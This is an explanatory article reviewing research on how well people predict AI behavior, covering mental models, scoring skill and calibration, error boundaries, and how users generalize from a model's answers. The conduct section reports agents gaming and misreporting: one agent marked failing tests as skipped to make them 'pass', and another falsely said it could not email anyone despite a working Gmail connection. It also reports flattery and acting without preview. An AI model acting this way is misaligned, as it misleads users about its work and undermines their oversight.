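# How well people predict AI behavior on routine and novel tasks

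## What it means to predict an AI system, and what makes a task novel

To use an AI system sensibly, a person has to predict how it will behave. A developer with a bug to fix decides whether to give it to a coding agent (a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own), which agent to use, and how closely to check the result. Each decision depends on a guess about how the work will go, made before the agent starts. The task is routine if the developer has often watched this agent do this kind of work under similar conditions, and novel if the task, the input or the setting is unlike those in which the developer has seen it work. One would expect people to guess better on routine tasks, but few studies measure the same people on both kinds, so the comparison mostly has to be pieced together from narrower experiments.

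*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) put 16 users of coding agents in roughly the developer's position. Each user supplied a recording of one of their sessions, which the researchers used to build a simulated version of that user. Three agents then redid part of the session, with the simulated user steering each one for up to three turns. Participants first predicted how the three agents would rank, then read the replays without knowing which agent was which and ranked them again. Fourteen of the 16 changed their ranking and 10 changed their top choice, even though they were predicting agents on their own work. The most common lesson, which 12 people drew, was that a smaller and cheaper model was enough for their session. ("Luna performed as well as Sol at a fraction of the cost," one wrote, of two OpenAI models.) The trials were short and the second ranking was also an opinion, so this is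 weak evidence about which agent was best.

### Output, success and conduct

People make such a guess using a mental model, an internal picture of how the system behaves. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), says that people build this model through interaction and shape it with what they already knew and expected. It gives the example of a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a list of files that the version-control tool Git leaves out of a project's history. That user may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company.

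A mental model can feed several kinds of prediction, and a person may be good at one and poor at another.

Output prediction, also called forward simulation in the research literature, means saying what a system will output for a given input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it by showing students 16 examples of a classifier's inputs and outputs, taking the examples away, and asking what the classifier would output for new inputs. They also tested counterfactual prediction, where a person sees an input and its output and then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. In tests like these, someone who knows nothing about an accurate classifier can still predict most of its outputs by solving the problems correctly. To keep this strategy from working, Hase and Bansal balanced the test items between cases the classifier got right and cases it got wrong.

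Success prediction means predicting whether a system will get a task right, without having to predict its output. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), players see a question and its correct answer (the capital of France, Paris) and enter a number between 0 and 1 for how likely GPT-4 is to answer correctly. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same format can be used for newer models. A player can be sure that the system will succeed without knowing how it will word its answer. A user may also know almost exactly what a chatbot will reply to a legal question but have no idea whether the reply is good law. Delegation depends most directly on success prediction. In the experiments in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were substantially more likely to let it make the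 decision.

To predict success case by case, a person needs to know the system's error boundary, which separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define it as a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each input according to whether the system's output is correct. They imagine a classifier that advises a doctor on which patients are likely to be readmitted to hospital, and that is wrong for all young patients with low blood pressure but right for everyone else. A doctor who knows this can override the classifier for those patients and accept its advice for the rest, but could not make that choice knowing only that the classifier is "about 90% accurate".

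Agents add a third thing to predict, because they act over many steps. The person handing over a job may want to know whether the agent will leave unrelated files alone, ask before it deletes something, or keep running up costs after it has got stuck. Call this conduct. It can go wrong while the task, on paper, succeeds. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts, largely with a language model as the classifier, for accounts of agents departing from what the user expected. They left out cases where the agent simply lacked the ability to do the job, and they still ended up with 23 categories of failure. One user had asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped. Pochampally (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 university students do five everyday tasks with a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw.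 The students regretted delegating when the agent acted without first showing them a preview, even where they rated the output a success. (Researchers on cockpits and cars have a name, automation surprise, for the moment when an automated system does something its operator did not expect.)

People who experience an agent's bad conduct don't automatically form a usable mental model of it. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific instance of bad conduct. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but when the researchers showed 16 of them a written scenario of this behavior, 13 said they had encountered it.

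These predictions differ from catching an error after seeing the output. Experiments can separate the two by withholding the output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 participants guess a simulated AI's classifications in 20 training trials, where they saw the classification after each guess, and then in 20 test trials, where they did not. The researchers point out that earlier experiments on incorrect explanations measured the joint accuracy of person and AI. Joint accuracy can change because people trust the advice more or less, even if they understand the system no better.

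The distinction matters for overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A bad forecast can lead to overreliance. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who puts the AI's chance of success at 0.70 when it is really 0.65, and who may delegate too much as a result. But a person can also forecast well and then fail to check the output. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and process control, in which even trained experts failed to detect errors they would otherwise have caught. Detection can also make up for poor prediction. For example, a programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests hardly needs to foresee which patches will fail. Detection probably helps least where the stakes are highest. Mittal and colleagues' participants rated the most severe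 conduct failures as also the hardest to notice. Those ratings don't test whether people notice the failures, but if they are even roughly right, much of the protection against severe failures has to come from expecting them.

### Four degrees of novelty

The mildest kind of novelty is a new input of a familiar kind. For the developer, that is another bug in the same code base, reported in the same way as the last thirty. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) calls a system's ability to handle such inputs "local generalization", meaning that it can handle new points from a known distribution after a dense sampling of examples. A track record is very useful here. If the agent fixed 28 of the last 30 bugs, it will probably fix most of the next 30, though the developer can't tell from the count alone which ones it will miss.

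Distribution shift, which is harder to spot, is a change between the inputs that developers trained a system on, or that users observed it handling, and the inputs it now receives. Inputs outside the old range are called out-of-distribution. Suppose the bug reports start coming from customers instead of colleagues, and get shorter and vaguer. Kim and colleagues' replays of 58 recorded tasks with five models suggest that this might be a different job for the system, though the developer may well think of it as the same one. Most people would not think to count how a user asks as part of the task. In the replays, GPT-6 Sol ranked first when the user's opening request was detailed and third when it was brief. On tasks where users made further requests in response to what happened along the way, GPT-6 Sol ranked fourth and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked fourth on tasks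 without such requests. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact rankings deserve little weight.

A task can also be novel because it is of a new type, as when a developer who has only ever asked for bug fixes asks for a security review. Chollet calls the corresponding ability broad generalization, which includes handling situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. The person predicting has no track record for the new type of task and must extrapolate from other evidence.

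A new setting, with new tools or permissions, is a different sort of novelty because the task itself may be unchanged. An agent might be fixing the same kind of bug as last week, but now be able to send email or write to the live database. Thirty good patches are decent evidence that the next patch will be good, but very little evidence about how the agent will use email. So a prediction that the agent will succeed at the task may still hold in the new setting even if a prediction about how it will behave does not. People can also be wrong about which tools an agent has, and the agent's own account does not always help. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection had an agent that reported being unable to email anyone when it had a working Gmail connection.

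These degrees of novelty are not strictly ordered. A trivial request in a setting with new permissions can be riskier to predict than a new type of task in a sandbox, and in practice changes often occur together.

They also leave open the question of whom the task is new to. Chollet separates situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to its developer as well. For prediction, the user has to come into it too. Take an accountant who has closed the books every month for ten years in her firm's home-made ledger format. Nothing could be more familiar to her, and no model has met that format in training. Ask her about Portuguese sales tax and she is lost, while a language model's training data may well contain a great deal about it. Her sense of what is ordinary is a poor guide to what is ordinary for the model, and she cannot inspect the training data to check. (Watching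 does help. Once she has seen the system work through fifty of her ledgers, the task is routine for her in the sense that matters here, whatever the training data contained.)

A task can also become novel in two ways without the user seeing any change. The first is a representation mismatch, which Bansal and colleagues describe. Cases that differ for the model look identical to the person, who then cannot understand why the system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The second is an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how users learn what a system is good at over many interactions. A new version can break those expectations even when the task is the same.

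### Scoring a prediction

Accuracy, the most obvious score, is the share of predictions that turn out right. It is badly misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley began forecasting twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions of the United States. According to the counts in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

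That 98.2% is the base rate: the share of cases with the commoner outcome, and so the score of someone who always predicts it. Skill over the base rate measures how much of the remaining room a predictor has used:

skill = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

A perfect predictor scores 1, someone who does no better than always predicting the more common outcome scores 0, and someone who does worse scores below 0. Finley scores about −0.86, even though he correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes. His forecasts were informative, since a tornado followed 28% of the time when he forecast one and less than 1% of the time when he did not. The score doesn't reflect this because the formula treats a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad. A careful user who flags ten AI outputs as doubtful and catches three errors could also score poorly, so a score near zero is a reason to check which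 kinds of mistakes someone made before calling them ignorant.

The rankings from the 16 coding-agent users can also be compared with a chance baseline. A random ordering of three agents will differ from any given ranking five times out of six, and will have a different agent on top two times out of three. For 16 people, that comes to about 13 changed rankings and 11 changed top choices. The actual figures were 14 and 10, so the users' predictions did about as well as random ordering, though with so few people this is only a rough check.

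In an invented example, a system succeeds on 95% of a user's routine tasks and 60% of the novel ones, and the user always predicts success.

| | Routine tasks | Novel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (the system succeeds) | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy of always predicting success | 95% | 60% |
| Skill of always predicting success | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy needed for a skill of 0.4 | 97% | 76% |
| Brier score when always saying "95% likely" | 0.048 | 0.363 |
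| Brier score when always stating the base rate | 0.048 | 0.240 |

The user has no skill at predicting the system on either routine or novel tasks. Accuracy alone makes the user look like an expert on routine tasks who struggles with novel ones, but the whole 35-point drop comes from the system. A skilled predictor's accuracy can also fall without any loss of skill, as when someone scores 97% on routine tasks and 76% on novel ones, a drop of 21 points.

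The Brier score in the last two rows measures predictions stated as probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the squares for both outcomes, so its version runs from 0 to 2. Brier showed that a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another gets the best score by stating the base rate every time. Our user can therefore do quite well on routine tasks by always saying "95%". A user who doesn't notice that the base rate has changed and keeps saying 95% on novel tasks scores 0.363, compared with 0.240 for stating the new base rate.

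Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the prediction turns out right. It differs from accuracy, as one overconfident player of Carlini's game learned from the results page: lower confidence would have earned a better score with exactly the same accuracy. It also differs from skill. If the system succeeds on 95% of routine tasks, a user who says "95%" for each one is perfectly calibrated, but those predictions don't separate the successes from the failures. Calibration can also look fine overall while being poor on the cases that matter most. The weather scientists of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warn that pooling unlike cases biases the results toward whichever kind is most common. If nine in ten of the user's tasks are routine, the system succeeds 91.5% of the time overall. A user who says "91.5%" about everything is then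 perfectly calibrated on the pooled record but overconfident by more than 30 points on every novel task.

How much a user loses by always expecting the system to succeed depends on the stakes. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, users earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for declining the advice, so accepting paid off only when the system was more than 80% likely to be right. With these payoffs, a user who always expects success makes an average of 3 cents on each routine task and loses an average of 4 on each novel one. That loss would be hard to foresee from the user's record on routine tasks, where someone who knew the error boundary perfectly would have been only five points more accurate.

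## Learning to predict a system by watching it work

A developer who wants to know where a coding agent fails usually has to work it out from the patches she has seen. Suppose three of the last four bad patches involved time zones. She notices the pattern, remembers it as a rule (this agent is bad with dates), and applies the rule to the next bug report that mentions a calendar. She then keeps or revises the rule depending on whether the new patch is good.

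*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) describes learning to predict a system as a loop of three steps, taken from research on mental models going back to the 1980s. A person recognizes a regularity in what the system does, represents it as a mental model, and applies the model to a new case. If any step fails, the prediction fails. On a routine task, a person has been through this loop many times, but she may still have learned very little, for instance because the system's failures follow a pattern she would never think to look for.

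### What makes a system easy to learn

Popowski and colleagues set one condition for each step and argue that people can predict a system accurately if and only if it meets all three conditions.

A person can recognize the regularity only if the concept behind it is *available*, meaning that it comes readily to mind. If a social media feed ranks posts by likes, the concept is available because the number of likes appears under every post, but it would not be if the feed ranked posts by how many bananas the author ate that day. Availability also depends on the setting. For example, few people looking at a page of political posts would think to ask which ones mention sports.

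To represent the regularity, the person needs a *compact* concept, one that holds together as a single idea. A feed built on likes, views and reposts can be compact because many people already group those three signals as "engagement". Likes minus toxicity plus recency can't be grouped like this. What counts as a single idea varies with expertise, so a physician may see one disorder where a layperson sees a list of symptoms.

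Finally, the system has to be *aligned* with the person, meaning that both apply the concept in the same way. (In AI safety, the word usually concerns human values and goals.) Almost everyone agrees on which of two posts is newer, but people disagree about which is funnier, so a feed that ranks by humor will surprise many of them even if they know how it ranks posts. A system can also be poorly aligned with everyone because its classifier makes many mistakes.

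To test the theory, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each to one of 25 ranking algorithms, about 50 per algorithm. Participants first studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with posts the algorithm ranked very high at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom, but were not told how the ranking worked. Next they practiced on pairs of posts, choosing the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher and then learning whether they were right. In the test they did the same for new pairs without feedback. Random guessing would score 50%.

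Participants averaged 85% on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the other 20. Their skill over the base rate was 0.70 on the five and 0.08 on the 20. The two groups of algorithms didn't overlap, with averages of 79.6% on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the 20. The researchers also found no evidence that meeting only one or two of the conditions helped.

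Some of the algorithms show how little this has to do with computational complexity:

| Ranking | How it worked | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Ratings by GPT-4o, a large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severe toxicity | A deep learning model that platforms use for content moderation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas | Commas as a share of all punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
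| Engagement ratio | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Caring | A smaller language model with middling accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |

People predicted the first two rankings about 80% of the time or better, and the other three no more than about 60% of the time. They could predict GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality without following its computation, which nobody can do, because a person's own judgment of which post is better written will usually match the model's. Ranking posts by their number of commas takes only a few lines of code, but people reading posts about an election are unlikely to think of counting commas, though a few participants worked it out. People also did poorly on two other rankings by GPT-4o, which rated posts by how much they mentioned time and how much they related to winter.

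This is fairly good news for anyone predicting how a language model will handle ordinary requests, because much of what people ask for, such as a polite email or a short summary, corresponds to concepts they already have. But a person who predicts a model by applying her own idea of good writing won't foresee the cases where the model applies that idea badly. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that predicting errors may require a different kind of understanding, often including some knowledge of how the system works inside.

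Participants' descriptions of the algorithms they watched suggest that people had more trouble finding the right rule than applying it. Only 133 of the 1,250 described a rule that matched the real one closely or completely, and 125 of those had been watching one of the five predictable algorithms. People whose description matched completely scored 97.5% on average, so those who found the rule could usually apply it. People who hadn't found it tended to rely on the most visible features. For example, 44% of those whose algorithm ignored engagement thought that engagement mattered. More than 50 people described adding features to their rule when practice showed it was wrong, and some ended up with a list, such as views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Such a list is hard to refute or to use for prediction because it doesn't say how the items combine.

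Some participants predicted their algorithm very well using the wrong rule. One always picked the shorter post and scored 87%, although her algorithm ranked posts by the engagement ratio in the table. Two others, whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns, predicted it almost perfectly from the age of the posts. These rules worked because length and age correlated with the real criteria in this collection of posts. They might well have failed in a different collection, and the participants could not have known this from their scores. A long record of correct predictions on routine tasks is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.

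The researchers registered their hypothesis before running the study, which counts in the theory's favor. But alignment means that the person and the algorithm reach the same result from the same concept, so it isn't very surprising that alignment goes with accurate prediction. It is more informative that people failed to predict aligned algorithms when the concept was obscure or came in several pieces. The researchers also chose clear cases, some of them contrived, and asked about pairs of posts that the algorithm ranked far apart, whereas real systems will often be less clear-cut.

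The experiment also covered only political posts in social media feeds. It took about 20 minutes, while people normally form theories about a feed over weeks or months and pick up ideas from other users. The algorithms were not personalized and did not change during the study. With more time, people might find rules that nobody spotted in one sitting, but on a real platform the algorithm may change before they find them.

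### Learning where a system fails

People can know how a system usually behaves without knowing its error boundary. Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn that boundary, using the game whose payoffs appeared above (plus 4 cents for accepting good advice, minus 16 for accepting bad). Players worked on an imaginary assembly line where an AI called Marvin labeled objects as defective or not. A random process decided which objects were defective, so players couldn't get better at the task itself and could only learn when to overrule Marvin.

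One player's record illustrates the loop. Marvin mislabeled every small circle and labeled everything else correctly. The player accepted a wrong label on a small red circle, lost money, and began overruling Marvin on small red circles. She then accepted wrong labels on several small blue circles before she learned to overrule those too. Later she made another mistake on a small red circle. After about 45 rounds she seems to have worked out the whole rule, and she played perfectly from then on. That is a lot of rounds to learn a two-feature rule when the objects had only three visible features.

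Players did worse when the rule had two parts (say, red squares and also small circles), and worse again when the objects had more visible features. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on the others, players learned more slowly but still improved. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to 50% throughout.

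Part of the trouble may be that a correct rule was worth less in this version. Under the game's payoffs, accepting Marvin's advice on objects outside the rule earned 4 cents each time if Marvin never erred there, but only 1 cent on average if it erred 15% of the time. The other part is that players who had the rule right kept getting feedback that contradicted it. The same thing happened to a participant in Popowski and colleagues' study, who suspected, essentially correctly, that the algorithm was separating news from opinion. The researchers had added random errors to the ranking, and the participant gave up the idea.

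Marvin is a toy system, and the results date from 2019. The experiments had 25 players per condition, and the researchers dropped the worst-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. Even so, the result about scattered errors seems relevant to language models. They can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, which gives users little basis for a rule about when the model will be wrong.

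### When an update breaks what people have learned

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by the same six researchers, tested what happens when an update changes the system partway through. Players worked with Marvin for 150 rounds, and after 75 rounds an update raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players the update only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it was now wrong only about small ones. For others the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Players did better after the first kind of update. After the second kind they did worse than if there had been no update, because they had to relearn when Marvin would be wrong, and their scores recovered only gradually.

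An update can make Marvin more accurate and still wipe out most of a player's earnings. Suppose the old Marvin labels 80 of 100 objects correctly, and a player knows exactly which 80. She accepts those labels, overrules the rest and earns 320 cents. The new Marvin mislabels only 15 objects, but suppose all 15 are among the 80 she trusts. If she carries on as before, she earns 260 cents on the 65 correct labels and loses 240 on the other 15, leaving her with 20 cents. This is the worst case for an update of this size, and she would presumably notice before long. A doctor who relies on a system for elderly patients, an example the researchers give, might notice more slowly and after more serious harm.

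The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Compatibility is 1 if the update introduces no new errors, and 65/80, or about 0.81, in the example above. To see what ordinary training produces, the researchers trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, giving the first of each pair 200 examples and the second 5,000. The second always performed better overall. Compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, and at 0.40 the new classifier got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger jump than most updates, so these figures may be lower than is typical. The researchers also found that developers can raise compatibility by penalizing new errors during training, and that the early gains reduced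 performance only slightly.

### Practice with feedback

Learning to predict a system by watching it work depends on finding out whether each prediction was right. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, measured how much this feedback helps. They used a visual question answering model, which took a picture and a question about it and chose an answer from a list of 1,000. Each crowd worker got a single question, such as "Is it raining?", and made predictions about the model's answers to it for 100 pictures. Some workers received feedback after each of the first 50 pictures. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

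One group predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Without feedback in the first half, they were right 62.7% of the time, slightly better than the 58.3% they would have scored by always expecting a correct answer. With feedback, their accuracy was 13 points higher. Another group tried to pick the exact answer the model would give, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%. Adding explanations of how the model works to the feedback made no measurable difference.

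People in the second group couldn't predict the model's answers well by answering the questions themselves, because the researchers had paired questions with random pictures, and earlier work suggested that about four in five such pairs make no sense. Instead, people learned patterns in the model's answers. It tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. When asked the time, it gave answers like "daytime" and never read a clock. It was bad at counting people and seemed to rely on the general layout of the scene. These patterns were simple enough to put into words, and 50 pictures with the same question were enough to reveal them.

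Practice helped participants much less in *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 149 people looked at pictures and predicted whether an image classifier would label each one as about baseball. They completed three blocks of 20 pictures, with feedback after every prediction. The classifier was more than 90% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the pictures so that it was right on 14 in each block. Participants who saw only the pictures and the feedback averaged 12.0 correct predictions in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third, when they could have scored 14 in each by always predicting that the classifier would be right.

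These participants knew baseball well enough to sort about 98% of the pictures correctly themselves, but they had trouble guessing where the classifier would differ from them. A score of 12.8 means that their predictions of failure included, on average, 1.2 more false alarms than hits in each block. One of the weaker performers wrote that the only thing that had changed during the experiment "was my confusion". Glasgow and colleagues report that participants also showed no learning over several trials in an earlier experiment by the same group, which Bos and others published in 2019. Those participants tended to assume that the classifier saw pictures much as they did.

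The skill formula puts the two studies on a common scale. For exact answers, the baseline is the score from always predicting the model's most common answer to each question.

| Study and prediction | Baseline | Little or no practice | After practice | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, success | 58% | 63% | 76% | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, exact answer | 31% | 21% | 51% | −0.15 to 0.29 |
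| Glasgow and colleagues, success | 70% | 60% | 64% | −0.33 to −0.20 |

The results may differ because the baseball classifier's errors followed no pattern that people could name. The classifier worked from 4,096 numbers that a neural network extracted from each picture, and the researchers deliberately picked many pictures whose numbers resembled those of the opposite category. In Popowski and colleagues' terms, the pattern was neither available nor compact. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways, but the amount of practice can't explain the difference. People predicting the baseball classifier had seen 40 pictures with feedback before the last block began, nearly as many as the 50 in the other study.

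Both systems are long obsolete, so it no longer matters that a question-answering model from 2016 can't count. The results about people may well have aged better. Feedback helped people a lot when the system's behavior followed simple patterns and hardly at all when it didn't, even though both tasks were highly repetitive.

### What people bring to the task

More recently, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 crowd workers French recordings with English translations by Whisper, a speech model that is still widely used. For each of 16 passages, participants chose which sentences to send to a professional for retranslation. A separate language model then used the resulting text to answer a question about the passage. A correct answer earned participants points, less a deduction for each sentence they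 had sent, and a wrong answer lost them points. The best strategy was to send only the sentence with the damaging error.

On average participants got better at this over the 16 passages, but the improvement depended on how much French they knew. Those with intermediate French improved fastest, and fluent speakers improved too, from a better start. The 13 people with only basic French didn't get closer to the best strategy. They drifted away from it, sending off more and more sentences to be safe. So the same practice with the same feedback taught some people where the system failed and taught others mainly to be afraid of it. (The groups are small, and the researchers sorted people partly by how well they rated translations during the experiment, so some of the difference between groups is built in.)

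Participants learned most easily to react to English that sounded incomplete or unnatural, and to noisy or ambiguous audio. They had the most trouble learning how topic affected Whisper's performance. Whisper did worse on sports passages than on science passages, but participants hardly learned this, even though they knew that every passage would be about one or the other.

That matters because participants could see the translation when they made their choices. Spotting a clumsy sentence is detection, which doesn't help someone decide whether to use the system before it has translated anything. A user can know the topic of a conversation in advance, but that was the cue participants learned worst. The experiment is therefore good evidence that practice improves detection, but much weaker evidence that it improves prediction.

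### Experience that does not correct expectations

In everyday use, people often get no score. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how much time people expect a chatbot to save on very simple tasks, like adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist or writing a short thank-you note. They asked 600 people to estimate how long such tasks would take with and without help, and had about 1,000 others do the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from zero.

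Almost all of the error was in people's estimates of how long they would take with the chatbot. Working alone, they expected to need 99 seconds and took 94. With the chatbot, they expected to need 43 seconds and took 86, and they spent more than half of that time writing the prompt. On the easier versions of the tasks, using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than working alone. When people imagined getting help from another, highly intelligent person, they expected to save only about 11 seconds.

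People were more likely to make this mistake after they had tried the chatbot and seen how long it took. In a further experiment with 592 people, some did two tasks with the chatbot and others did two tasks alone, and then everyone chose whether to use the chatbot for two more easy tasks. Those who had used the chatbot chose it again 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, even though people who chose the chatbot took about 7 seconds longer.

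Two tasks in one sitting is very little experience, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may simply have kept doing what they did before. Months of use might teach people better, but it might not. The timer was hidden, so participants had only their own sense of how long things took. People who use a chatbot at work are mostly in the same position, because they rarely do the same task with and without it and compare.

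The study measures how much time people predicted GPT-4o would save, not whether they could predict what it would output or whether it would be right. A person can know exactly what GPT-4o will answer to 27 + 56 and still be badly wrong about how long it takes to ask.

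## How people extend what they have seen to tasks they have not

When a developer asks her coding agent for its first security review, its record on bug fixes helps her predict how well it will do only if good bug fixes are evidence of good security reviews. She has to judge how strong that evidence is. Anyone who uses a general-purpose AI system makes judgments like this, because nobody can try it on every task beforehand.

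Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to extend what they have seen a model do to other questions the "human generalization function". They write it as b(x | x', f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after she has seen how f answered a different question, x'. Comparing this with b(x | f), her belief beforehand, shows how much the answer to x' changed her mind about x. Someone whose rule fits the model well can tell which tasks to use the model for after seeing only a few of its answers.

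### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa and colleagues measured the function with an online survey. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a large language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, which cover academic subjects, law, business and puzzles that researchers picked because language models did poorly on them. Participants did not know which model they were judging.

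In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, people who saw a model get one question right or wrong usually kept exactly the same estimate of its chance of getting the other right. To avoid filling the survey with such pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in each later round. The resulting 18,972 judgments heavily overrepresent pairs that people consider related.

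People's revisions followed patterns that BERT could learn. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it could tell which was which 81% of the time. A simpler predictor managed 69% using only two facts: whether the model had answered the first question correctly, and whether both questions came from the same task. So people were relying on more than the subject heading. (GPT-4, with ten examples to go on, managed only 64%.)

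Failures changed people's minds more often than successes did. For 10,000 random pairs of questions, the trained BERT predicted that people would revise their belief 32% of the time if the model got the first question right and 46% of the time if it got it wrong. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT was trained on a survey with many related pairs, but the survey responses showed the same difference.

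Some of the predicted changes in people's confidence are unsurprising. When a model gets a chemistry question wrong, people become less confident that it can answer one about metabolism, but when it knows a fact about a television sitcom, they become no more confident in its arithmetic. A right answer to a basic question about color is unlikely to change anyone's mind about whether the model can answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer may well do so. People seem to reason that a model that fails an easy question is unlikely to get a hard one right.

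### How a stronger model can do worse

What these beliefs cost depends on what people do with them. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong answer costs her α. If she believes the model will be right with probability b, her expected gain from using it is

b − α(1 − b)

which is positive only if b is greater than α/(1 + α). This is her deployment threshold. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, α is 1 and she should use the model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the assembly-line game with Marvin, α was 4, which gives the threshold of 80% mentioned earlier. A threshold of 99% corresponds to an α of 99.

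Vafa and colleagues give an example in which people do worse with the better of two models. Both models answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else, while Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries Model 1 soon learns to use it only for arithmetic. After seeing Model 2 solve arithmetic and multivariable calculus problems, she concludes that it can do mathematics in general, and so wrongly trusts it with single-variable calculus. Her conclusion would be safe for a person, since students learn single-variable calculus before multivariable calculus.

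Suppose she has ten questions of each kind. She gives Model 1 only the ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She gives Model 2 all thirty questions, and it gets twenty right and ten wrong. If α is 1, she gains 10 from either model. If α is 4, she still gains 10 from Model 1, but she gains 20 from Model 2's right answers and loses 40 on its wrong ones, which leaves her 20 worse off than if she hadn't used it.

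The researchers also prove a general version. If one model is at least as good as another on every question, and neither is always right or always wrong, there is some way of choosing questions for each model that makes the weaker one score higher. The proof doesn't show that people choose questions this way, but the survey found real cases of the same kind of mistake. People who saw a right answer about marginal propensity to consume, a quantity in economics, became more confident about a simple arithmetic problem, which Llama-2 70B then got wrong. Llama-2 70B also kept track of three soccer players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identically worded problem.

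To see how much this matters overall, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by what they call weighted generalized accuracy. For each pair of questions, the score is b if the model gets the second question right, and α(1 − b) if it gets it wrong. They then rescale the total to run from 0 to 1. High scores go to models that people trust on the right questions, and the penalty for misplaced trust grows with α. These are the scores of four of the eight:

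| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at a threshold of 50% and worst at 99%. Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, went from worst to best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident, so that people use these models too widely when mistakes are serious.

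The ranking at 99% only weakly supports this. The best and worst scores differ by only 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. The trained BERT also had to estimate people's beliefs, because the survey did not cover these particular models. And the score does not simulate a cautious user. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.38 means roughly that people gave the model a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly. A user who required 99% would not have used the model for them.

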